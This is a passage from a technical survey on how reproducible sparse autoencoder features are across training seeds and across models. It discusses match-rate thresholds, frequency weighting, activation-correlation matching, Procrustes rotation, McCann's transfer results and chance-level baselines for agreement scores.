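Here $e_i^{(0)}$ and $e_j^{(k)}$ are the decoder directions of feature $i$ in the anchor and feature $j$ in run $k$. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

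One study trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

The mean of $\hat p_i$ over features is a match rate, although it looks like a cosine. It equals the average of the nearest-neighbour match rates for the 95 pairs. It is therefore comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, apart from their extra condition on the encoder, but not directly comparable to Song and colleagues' 0.80.

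The spread of $\hat p_i$ shows whether some features recur more reliably than others, which no single pair of runs can show. If every feature in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs had an independent 42% chance of being shared with each of the eight other runs, then $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, of features would be missing from all eight. The actual share was about 35%. Their SAEs must therefore contain many features that hardly ever recur and others that recur almost every time.

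Paulo and Belrose also fitted curves to the share of unmatched features as the number of seeds grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted much better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many seeds were added. This extrapolates far beyond the nine seeds they used.

### What a threshold of 0.7 accepts

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees. If $u$ and $v$ both have length one, then

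$$v = 0.7\,u + 0.714\,w$$

where $w$ has length one and is perpendicular to $u$. The squared lengths of the two parts are 0.49 and 0.51, so slightly more than half of $v$ lies outside the direction it supposedly matches.

| Cosine | Angle | Squared length not shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 66° | 84% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 75% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 51% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 36% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% |

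Such a pair is still far more similar than two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions would be, but the two directions may not represent the same feature. For example, one run might learn perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square", while another learns an equal mixture of them, "blue square". The mixture has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.707$ with each part, so it matches either one at a threshold of 0.7 but neither at 0.75.

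Matching at 0.7 is also not transitive, since two features that both match a third can be up to 91 degrees apart. A high reappearance probability therefore doesn't guarantee that all the runs found the same direction. Comparing a feature's counterparts in the other runs with each other would show whether they did.

The threshold has become a convention without much direct support. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for Gemma Scope SAEs after exploratory analysis, but for a different purpose, which was to find the features of a larger SAE that would add new information to a smaller one. For GPT-2, features with a best cosine below 0.7 tended to add new information. Gerasimov and colleagues took their 0.7 from Leask and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues took theirs from Paulo and Belrose.

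Paulo and Belrose had a better reason to use a threshold, because the cosine similarities of their matched features formed two clusters, one high and one low. When two clusters are well separated, any threshold in the gap between them gives nearly the same match rate. Without such a gap, the match rate depends largely on the threshold chosen.

It is more informative to plot the match rate at every threshold:

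$$S(t) = \text{share of matched pairs with cosine at least } t$$

The match rate at 0.7 is the height of this curve at 0.7. If no cosine is negative, the area under the curve from 0 to 1 equals the mean cosine, which is PW-MCC for a one-to-one matching. In the worked example, the curve stays at 100% up to 0.50 and then at 33% up to 0.95, so the area is $0.50 + 0.45/3 = 0.65$, the mean found earlier. The curve also lets readers compare studies that use different thresholds. Li's overlap of 0.198 between seeds is for a threshold of 0.9, so readers can't compare it with a match rate at 0.7 without the rest of the curve.

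Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE. Raising it made every type look less stable but did not change their ranking. Rankings may therefore be more reliable than absolute match rates when a study reports only one threshold.

### Why 30%, 0.80 and "over 90%" can all be right

Published scores for agreement between seeds look contradictory. Paulo and Belrose report that earlier work had found over 90% of features shared between GPT-2 seeds. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) found a similarly high score in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They trained an SAE with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types, then retrained it five times with different seeds. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched, and the mean cosine was 0.886.

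| Source | Activations | Width | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | strict match rate | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | strict match rate | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | one-to-one match rate | 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | nearest-neighbour match rate | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | mean cosine | 0.80 |
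| Venhoff and colleagues | reasoning model, per sentence | 15 | one-to-one match rate | 93.3% |

The results differ partly because the studies measure agreement differently. A mean cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features match, and the strict rule lowers Paulo and Belrose's scores relative to the others. The dictionaries also differ in width, SAE type, training and underlying model.

Peng and colleagues give the clearest figures on width. They trained SAEs on embeddings from one of Google's Gemini models, where each embedding is a vector representing a whole text, and retrained three of the SAEs with a new seed. The share of features that matched across seeds fell as width increased, from 91.8% at 512 features to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768.

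Besides being wider, the widest SAE had 64 active features per text, while the others had 32. All three trained on the same number of examples, so the average feature fired about 128 million times in the narrowest SAE and 4 million times in the widest. Each agreement figure comes from a single pair of seeds.

The number of matching features rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, even as the share fell. Paulo and Belrose, who also found that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features, conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Peng and colleagues conclude that wider SAEs recover more of a fixed list of features, starting with the most common. Both descriptions fit these numbers. The share indicates how far to trust a feature picked at random, while the count indicates how many reproducible features a dictionary contains. The count alone can't show that a fixed list exists, because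 a wider SAE might reproducibly split the same concepts into finer features.

Increasing width can make features more or less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the share of unstable ones from 21.9% to 8.8% on layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M. So no single correction for width would make scores from different models comparable.

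Agreement also depends on the type of SAE, but studies conflict on which type does better. In GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs with a penalty on total feature activation than for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that 81% of features were stable in a ReLU SAE with about 62 features active, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with 64 active. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with much higher agreement for TopK SAEs than for standard ReLU SAEs.

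Many features in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs fired rarely and had low cosines, which lowered the average. This may explain part of the conflict, and so may the different models and the tuning for PW-MCC. Scoring the same set of SAEs with both measures, first over all features and then over only the frequent ones, would help settle it.

This also helps explain the earlier results of over 90%. Paulo and Belrose point out that those studies used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries. But *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, one of the two they cite, used dictionaries of 46,080 features, of which about 26,000 were alive in its standard SAE. That isn't especially small, so ReLU is probably the more important difference in that case. Paulo and Belrose also say that this paper measured similarity by mean maximum cosine, which is not a share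 of features.

Higher agreement can come with worse reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, and their TopK SAE explained 89%. Raising the number of active features in a TopK SAE from 32 to 80 improved explained variance from 86% to 90% but reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as the number of active features rose. An agreement score should therefore always be reported with the explained variance and the number of active features.

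Training length accounts for some of the remaining differences, though probably not all. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Rare features count as much as common ones

Match rates and PW-MCC give every feature the same weight, whether it fires on every tenth token or once in a million. Suppose a dictionary has 10 features that each fire 1,000 times in a sample and 90 that each fire 10 times. If all the common features match and none of the rare ones do, the match rate is 10%. Yet matched features account for 10,000 of the 10,900 firings, or 92%. Weighting by frequency gives this second figure:

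$$R_w = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, m_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is how often feature $i$ fires and $m_i$ is 1 if it has a match and 0 otherwise. Replacing $m_i$ with the cosine of the matched pair gives a weighted mean cosine.

Song and colleagues break down the cosines of matched TopK features by frequency. The last column below is an estimate that uses the geometric midpoint of each range as its typical rate.

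| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine | Share of features | Share of firings (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 15.6% | 0.1% |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 61.6% | 10% |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 21.8% | 75% |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.2% | 15% |

The three rarest groups make up 78% of the features but only about a tenth of the firings. The plain average over the table is 0.83, and weighting by estimated firings raises it to 0.89. The gap is small because even fairly rare features matched well in this tuned SAE. It would be much larger in a dictionary whose rare features seldom match.

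In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, unstable features contribute little to a typical activation. They make up about 10% of the GPT-2 dictionary, and each fires on 0.18% of tokens on average, so about 3 of the 64 features active on a token are unstable. Many respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

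However, how often a feature fires only imperfectly predicts whether it recurs across runs. In Paulo and Belrose's nine-seed comparison, the features that fired most often recurred in every run and the ones that fired least often recurred in none. But many unmatched features fired more often than the average feature that recurred in every run.

A few very common features can keep a weighted average high even when thousands of others fail to match. In Song and colleagues' table, for example, 33 features account for roughly 15% of all firings. Rare features may matter most to someone searching a model for signs of rare but dangerous behaviour, and a high weighted score would then be misleading. Someone who mainly wants to describe the model's typical activations can reasonably give the weighted score priority. Reporting both the weighted and unweighted scores, with a separate threshold curve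 for each frequency range, lets readers judge the agreement for the features they care about.

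## Comparing features from two different models

Separately trained models don't share coordinates, because the direction that represents a concept in each model is largely an accident of training. A transformer layer reads the activation through some weight matrices and writes to it through others, so if we rotated every activation and adjusted those matrices to compensate, the model would give the same outputs, apart from some details of normalisation.

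Suppose model A represents French text along $(1,0)$ and legal text along $(0,1)$. Model B is the same model with its activation space rotated by 90 degrees, so it represents French text along $(0,1)$ and legal text along $(-1,0)$. The two French features have a cosine of 0, as do the two legal features, so it wrongly looks as if neither feature replicated. A's legal feature and B's French feature have a cosine of 1, so they wrongly look like the same feature.

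There are two common ways to compare features from models whose activation spaces have different coordinates. One is to match features by when they fire, which doesn't involve coordinates. The other is to fit a rotation that aligns the two activation spaces before comparing directions.

### Activation correlation and overlap

To match by firing pattern, researchers run the same text through both models and record how strongly each feature fires on each token. Let $f_i(t)$ be the strength of feature $i$ from the first model on token $t$, and $g_j(t)$ that of feature $j$ from the second. Their activation correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation over tokens:

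$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (f_i(t) - \bar f_i)(g_j(t) - \bar g_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_i(t) - \bar f_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (g_j(t) - \bar g_j)^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. A simpler measure ignores strength. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of tokens on which the two features are active, their overlap is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

Both measures can mislead. The examples below use a sample of 30,000 tokens and features that are either on or off.

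| Pair of features | Firings of each | Shared firings | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, each fires once, on the same token | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same concept, detected unreliably | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated, but both fire on all padding | 6,300 | 6,000 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Unrelated, but both fire only on full stops | 1,000 | 667 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

For rare features, a single token can decide the result. Suppose 3,000 features in each dictionary fire exactly once in the sample, at random positions. Each feature in the first dictionary then has a 9.5% chance of firing on the same token as at least one feature in the second, so about 285 features would have a perfect match by chance.

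Real rare features can give more misleading overlaps than random ones, because they may fire together. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a cluster of extremely rare features, 95% of which fired on the same input. Their encoder directions were almost identical, but their decoder directions were not. If that input were the only one in a sample to activate the cluster, every pair of features that fired on it would have an overlap of 1.

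Padding (filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length) causes the opposite problem, because there is so much of it. In the third row, both features fire on 6,000 padding tokens, but one also fires on 300 tokens about cities and the other on a separate 300 about chemistry. Leaving out the padding reduces the correlation from 0.94 to −0.01 and the overlap to zero.

Punctuation is harder to deal with, because models can store information about a whole sentence at its full stop. In the fourth row, the sample has 1,500 full stops, and each feature fires on 1,000 of them independently of the other. They share 667 firings by chance. Their correlation is zero among the full stops but 0.66 over all tokens, because neither fires anywhere else. Calculating the correlation within one class of tokens exposes this kind of match.

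Features are also harder to compare when the two models use different tokenizers. One tokenizer may treat "unhappiness" as a single token while another splits it into three, so there is no token $t$ on which to compare the two features. Most studies therefore compare only models that share a tokenizer. One could instead compare each feature's highest activation over a word or a whole text, but this discards the exact position where the feature activated.

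### Selecting pairs before scoring them

An early large study of this kind is Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, a later version of the paper on universal feature spaces mentioned earlier. It compared several pairs of models with a common tokenizer, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and different versions and sizes of Gemma. The procedure was as follows:

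1. Run about 30,000 tokens through both Pythia models (22,500 for Gemma) and pair each feature with its most correlated counterpart.
2. Remove pairs with a correlation below 0.1, pairs whose strongest activations include punctuation, blank space or padding, and pairs whose top five tokens have no keyword in common.
3. Remove pairings in which several features share a partner.
4. List the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs in matching order and compare the two lists with SVCCA, which measures how well linear combinations of the two lists line up, and RSA, which compares the distances between features within each list.
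5. Shuffle the pairing at random and recalculate both scores, to get a baseline.

Neither the SVCCA score nor the RSA score changes if one model's space is rotated, so the method avoids the problem with raw cosines. The scores were highest for middle layers. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

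These scores describe only the pairs that passed the filters, typically about 20% of all pairs but 7% for two Llama models. A high score therefore can't show that the dictionaries as a whole are similar. Lan and colleagues conclude only that similar subspaces exist alongside many features found in just one SAE.

The filters also had a large effect on the scores. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same small model, removing pairs that fired on full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing pairs that fired on seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. In one comparison of Pythia layers, removing shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. There are good reasons to distrust the removed pairs, as the full-stop example shows. But Lan and colleagues justify the filters partly on the grounds that they raise the scores, and choosing filters that way biases the scores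 upwards. Choosing the filters on one pair of models and applying them unchanged to others would avoid this.

The pairs are selected using firing patterns, while the scores use decoder weights, so the selection doesn't make the test circular. But firing patterns and decoder weights are related. If two features in model A fire on similar tokens, and each has a highly correlated partner in model B, those partners must also fire on fairly similar tokens. Features that fire alike within a model tend to have similar decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2. So the selection probably guarantees some resemblance between the two models' arrangements of decoder vectors, and it is unclear how much of the 0.70 comes from this.

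The p-values show that, in most of the main comparisons, no more than about one in a hundred random pairings scored as high as the real one. This is good evidence that the features' firing patterns are related to where their decoder vectors lie. It doesn't show that the resemblance between the two models is strong, because with thousands of pairs even a slight resemblance would score higher than every random pairing. It also doesn't show that the resemblance is detailed. If the models were alike only in having date features in one region and emotion features in another, random pairings would still score lower because they would mix the two groups.

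Lan and colleagues ran a stricter test that partly addresses this, by shuffling pairs only within a topic. These are the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M:

| Topic | Pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
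| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

All six topics scored higher than the shuffled pairings on both measures, so the resemblance goes beyond broad topics. How strong it is depends heavily on the measure. Countries rank second by SVCCA but close to last by RSA. In the Gemma models, the 21 pairs for countries did not score clearly higher than the shuffled pairings ($p = 0.07$). Some topics may also contain smaller clusters. Four of the 24 Pythia-70M features for emotions fired on "free" and four on "pain", and features for the same word could account for part of the score.

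The small sample is another weakness. The Pythia-70M SAEs had 32,768 features, of which 16 were active on each token, so the average feature fired about 15 times in 30,000 tokens. Many must have fired once or never. Lan and colleagues repeated the Pythia comparison with 90,000 tokens and got similar scores at all but one layer, which suggests that the overall pattern is sound but doesn't show that the individual pairs are right.

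A control experiment used a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights everywhere except in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. SAEs trained on this copy had very low similarity to SAEs trained on the real model, and only 1% of pairs passed the filters. So the scores depend on what the real models have learned, not just on the text. But the SAEs in this control were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for the public ones in the main comparison. With SAEs trained this briefly, even comparisons between real models kept only 2–4% of pairs.

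Training two SAEs on the same model with different seeds shows how much similarity scores depend on the SAEs themselves. With 100 million training tokens, SVCCA between the same layers averaged only 0.376, lower than many of the scores between different models with better SAEs. A low score between two models is therefore hard to interpret without a score for two SAEs trained in the same way on one model.

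### Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) matched features of Pythia-160M to those of Mamba-130M, a model that has no attention mechanism and instead carries a running summary from token to token. The two models share a tokenizer and training data. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models and recorded activations on a million tokens. They scored each Pythia feature by its highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer.

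The average covers the whole Pythia dictionary because no pairs were removed. Taking the highest of nearly 590,000 correlations inflates the score, and this inflation was estimated using random SAEs with the same width and sparsity.

| Pythia features compared with | Mean highest correlation |
|---|---|
| new SAEs on the same model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on Pythia trained with another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
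| random SAEs | below 0.196 in 99% of repetitions |

Changing only the SAE seed lowers the correlation from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.08, and switching to Mamba by a further 0.04, to 0.681. Most of the total drop also appears between SAEs on one model, so the difference in architecture can't explain all of it. The drop from switching architecture may be slightly understated, because the search for a match covers 24 layers in Mamba and only 12 in Pythia.

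Wang and colleagues also found that, for more than 60% of features, the score with Mamba and the score with the retrained Pythia differed by less than 0.05. The positions of the matches add to the evidence. A feature in Pythia's layer $l$ most often had its best match around Mamba's layer $2l$, which is at the same relative depth, even though nothing in the matching procedure favoured such matches.

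The highest correlations are weaker evidence of similarity between models than they appear. Over a quarter of Pythia features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but features with correlations near 1 were mostly very simple ones that fire on a single token, such as a particular word, suffix or punctuation mark. Any language model has to represent which token it is reading, so two models can agree on these features while processing those tokens differently. A useful extra baseline would be each feature's highest correlation with the presence of a single token. Subtracting it would show how much agreement remains beyond what the input explains.

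More abstract features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and those with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Two features can respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples of it, which lowers their correlation and can hide a real match. Because a low correlation could mean either that the other model lacked the concept or that the concept was abstract, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

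More recent work compares models without pairing features. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained TopK SAEs on the outputs of language, text-embedding and image models, then tested whether items, such as images or words, that are close neighbours in one model are also neighbours in another. This doesn't require shared coordinates or a shared tokenizer, because each item has one vector per model. The sparse SAE codes often agreed better between image and text models than the original vectors did. This suggests that SAEs pick out structure the models share, but it doesn't show that individual features correspond, because many different dictionaries could produce the same neighbours.

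Their results also suggest that some disagreement over rare features comes from the models themselves. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more closely on common words than on rare ones. The error appeared to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as one would expect if models estimate rare words from fewer examples. Comparing the models on more text makes the correlations more precise, but it can't remove that source of disagreement.

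### Fitting a rotation first

The second remedy needs activations from both models on the same tokens. Let $A_0$ and $A_N$ be the two tables of activations, with one row per token and each column's average subtracted. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings the second table as close as possible to the first:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \|A_N O - A_0\|_F$$

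Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution takes one singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix:

$$A_N^\top A_0 = U S V^\top, \qquad R = U V^\top$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose model A's activations on a French text and a legal text are $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Model B's are $(0,3)$ and $(-2,0)$. Leaving out the centring, the formula gives

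$$A_N^\top A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 \\ 9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying B's French direction $(0,1)$ by $R$ gives $(1,0)$, and its legal direction $(-1,0)$ becomes $(0,1)$. Both now have a cosine of 1 with their counterparts in A. After this step, all the methods for matching by direction work as before.

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can't create agreement by stretching one space to fit the other, but it can still overfit. A rotation of Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional activations has $512 \times 511 / 2 = 130{,}816$ adjustable numbers, so researchers should fit it on many more tokens than dimensions and test it on text they didn't use for fitting. Comparing models of different sizes requires a more flexible map.

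### A puzzle in McCann's transfer results

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used Procrustes to test whether an SAE trained on one model works on another. The models were nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds, as well as small two-layer transformers trained to track nested brackets. An SAE applied directly to another Pythia's activations had negative explained variance at every location tested from the third layer's output onwards, meaning that its reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation. After one rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 across the locations tested.

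The same problem arose within a single training run. When an SAE for one layer of the finished Pythia was transferred between an early checkpoint and the final one, its explained variance was $-0.86$, and a rotation raised it to 0.73. This is only one layer of one model, but it suggests that checkpoints of the same run may need aligning. Fine-tuned models are often easier to compare with their base models. McCann cites earlier work showing that SAEs transfer between base and chat versions of a model with only light retraining.

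The recovery shows that the two activation spaces have similar overall shapes after rotation, but it is weak evidence that the models share features. In one of McCann's baselines for the bracket models, SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Real activations from another model scored 0.976 to 0.990 after rotation. The noise contains no learned concepts, so a score in this range requires little more than the right covariance, and a rotation can align covariances.

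Comparing firing patterns is a stricter test. McCann applied one Pythia model's SAE to two models and correlated each feature's activations on the same tokens. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, with 15% to 51% of features exceeding 0.5. Rotation helps, but most of the detailed firing pattern still differs in most layers, even where reconstruction is nearly perfect.

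McCann also added unrotated steering vectors from one Pythia model to others. The vectors disturbed the outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model, which McCann describes as "inverted" transfer. But a larger disturbance doesn't show that the effect has reversed, and a randomly rotated vector would usually be almost perpendicular to the intended direction rather than opposite to it. In a blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would restore their effect, but doesn't test this.

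Even before any rotation, the average best cosine between decoder directions from different Pythia models was 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers, and at least 99% of features there had a match above 0.5. McCann concludes that the decoders line up while the encoders read from a rotated space.

But McCann also finds that the fitted rotations look completely random. For a random rotation in $d$ dimensions, the distance $\|R - I\|_F$ should be about $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 32.00 for Pythia-70M, and the average was 31.99. The eigenvalues also had the distribution expected of random rotations. (That check can't detect every kind of structure, since a cyclic shift of the coordinates would pass it too, though McCann separately ruled out simple reorderings.)

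These two findings conflict. A random rotation sends each feature to an unrelated direction, and two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512} = 0.04$. The largest of 4,096 such cosines averages about 0.16, and even with 16,384 features it stays under 0.2, so a match above 0.5 should practically never happen.

An SAE's decoder has to rebuild activations in the same space that its encoder reads from, so if the models' features are rotated, the decoder directions must rotate too, not just the encoders. Taken at face value, McCann's numbers are evidence against the dictionaries being the same up to a random rotation. If the raw decoders already match, applying that rotation to one of them would ruin the match.

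Shared starting weights could explain the high cosines. If McCann initialised every SAE with the same random numbers and the decoders barely moved during training, the decoders would match regardless of what the models had learned. By the earlier formula for a shared start, a cosine of 0.92 corresponds to each decoder direction moving about 16 degrees from its start, with the movements in different SAEs unrelated to each other. Small movements are plausible because the Pythia SAEs had only 65,536 distinct tokens to learn from, compared with 200 million in Li's main runs. A nearly random decoder can still reconstruct well if enough features fire at once, because 4,096 directions are far more than are needed to span a 512-dimensional space.

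The paper and the blog post don't describe how McCann initialised the SAEs, so the puzzle remains. An error in calculating the cosines could also explain it. McCann has released the code, so a quick check for shared starting weights would be to count how many features have their best match at their own index. A better experiment would be to start each SAE from different weights and report the decoder cosines before and after rotation. If the features are shared up to a random rotation, the cosines should be about 0.16 before rotation and much higher afterwards.

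## Finding the chance level and the uncertainty of a score

A raw agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated decompositions would score and how much the score would change if the SAEs were retrained. Unrelated dictionaries for Pythia-70M, for example, have best-match cosines of about 0.16, four times the typical cosine of two random directions, because each feature's best match is chosen from thousands of candidates.

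### The best of many random directions

The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. If both vectors have length one, we can rotate the axes so that the fixed direction lies along one of them, and the cosine is then one entry of the random vector. The squared entries of that vector add up to 1, so each has an average of $1/d$.

In high dimensions this cosine is close to normally distributed, so the probability that it exceeds $t$ is very roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ random candidates, about $F e^{-dt^2/2}$ exceed $t$. The best candidate lies near the point where this number falls to 1:

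$$F e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the size of many of the SAEs above, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 9.70}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

The formula slightly overestimates the average, which is nearer 0.14. Liu derived a more exact version whose predictions came within 0.03% of the scores of random dictionaries in 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

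Width has little effect on the chance level, which depends on width only through its logarithm. Going from 16,384 to 131,072 features raises the chance level only from 0.16 to 0.18. The number of dimensions matters much more, since halving it multiplies the chance level by 1.4.

In 768 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine above 0.7 with probability less than one in $10^{100}$, so two random dictionaries would have a match rate of zero at that threshold. Correcting for chance matters mainly for mean cosines and for spaces with few dimensions.

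### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

Researchers often test SAEs on small artificial data, where chance levels can be very high. For 16 features in 8 dimensions the formula gives 0.83, which is far too high because the normal approximation fails in so few dimensions. The exact distribution is easy to write down, however. The probability that a random direction has an absolute cosine of at most $t$ with a fixed one is

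$$G(t) = \frac{32}{5\pi}\int_0^t (1-s^2)^{5/2}\,ds$$

The best of 16 stays below $t$ with probability $G(t)^{16}$, so its average is

$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - G(t)^{16}\right)dt \approx 0.68$$

The chance level for nearest-neighbour matching is $1 - G^{16}$. Even at a threshold of 0.7, $G$ is 0.964 and $0.964^{16}$ is 0.56, so 44% of the features would match by chance.

One-to-one matching must score lower. Suppose the features choose partners in turn, each taking the best one left. The first has 16 candidates and an expected cosine of 0.68, while the last has a single candidate and an expected cosine of 0.29. The average over all 16 turns is about 0.58. The Hungarian algorithm does at least as well as this and can't beat nearest-neighbour matching, so its chance level lies between 0.58 and 0.68, probably near the lower end. Roughly 0.6 is a reasonable figure. (Both chance levels are estimates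 from geometry, not published measurements.)

Song and colleagues report a one-to-one score of 0.63 for standard SAEs in this setting, against 0.97 for TopK SAEs. The 0.63 is close to what random directions would get, so it is little evidence of partial success.

The toy case also shows why each score needs its own chance level. A nearest-neighbour score of 0.66 is slightly below the chance level for that score, but it would look better than chance if compared with the one-to-one baseline of 0.6. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) presents a benchmark that compares each stability score with a random-dictionary baseline for that score. It also checks decoder similarity against firing patterns, causal tests and artificial data with known features.

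### The same problem with firing patterns

Correlations between firing patterns also have a chance level, which depends on the number of samples. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) studies the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the score PW-MCC is based on, in its original use of comparing a model's learned outputs with the known factors that generated the data. MCC averages correlations instead of cosines.

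If an output has nothing to do with a factor, their correlation over $n$ samples has mean 0 and standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The argument used for cosines then gives, for the best of $m$ outputs,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

To test this, Joshi and colleagues replaced the learned outputs with pure noise. The formula column below corresponds to $m = 10$.

| $m/n$ | Formula | MCC reported for noise |
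|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

They attribute the gap between the columns to the loose approximation and the heavier tails of correlations in small samples. That can't be the whole explanation if both columns use the same sizes. With 10 noise outputs and 20 samples, the best absolute correlation can't average more than 0.56, even if several outputs can be matched to the same partner. Scoring on a small held-out part of the samples could also contribute. The direction of the effect isn't in doubt, but the 0.83 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

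Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable once $m/n$ reaches about 0.1. This rule is too strict for large dictionaries, because the chance level depends on $m$ only through a logarithm. With 16,384 features and 30,000 tokens, $m/n$ is 0.55, but the formula gives a chance level of only 0.025.

The formula is best treated as a lower bound, because sparse features can have a much higher chance level than it gives. Suppose every feature fires on 10 of the 30,000 tokens at random. The probability that two features share at least one token is about 1 in 300, so roughly 55 of 16,384 candidates will share one with a given feature. The best correlation is then about 0.1, four times the formula's value. In about 7% of cases, some candidate shares two tokens and the best correlation is 0.2. The random SAEs that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline for Pythia and Mamba are a more realistic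 example. Their cut-off was 0.196, whereas the formula gives 0.005 for a million tokens and 590,000 candidates.

More samples remove this kind of inflation but not all kinds. In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues mixed the true factors together and varied how strongly the factors correlated. Take two factors with correlation $\rho$ and an output equal to one factor plus half the other. The output's correlation with its main factor is

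$$\frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}$$

This is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when $\rho = 0.9$, so a mixture can look like a clean match if its factors usually occur together. Joshi and colleagues also dropped factors from the output. MCC stayed at 1 even when only one factor remained, because it scores only matched pairs. When they instead spread each factor over several outputs, MCC was too low. It fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of outputs grew, although the outputs together still determined every factor.

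### What each baseline rules out

Random directions are the weakest of the usual baselines. Two decompositions can score above them for reasons that have little to do with shared features, and stronger baselines rule out some of those reasons.

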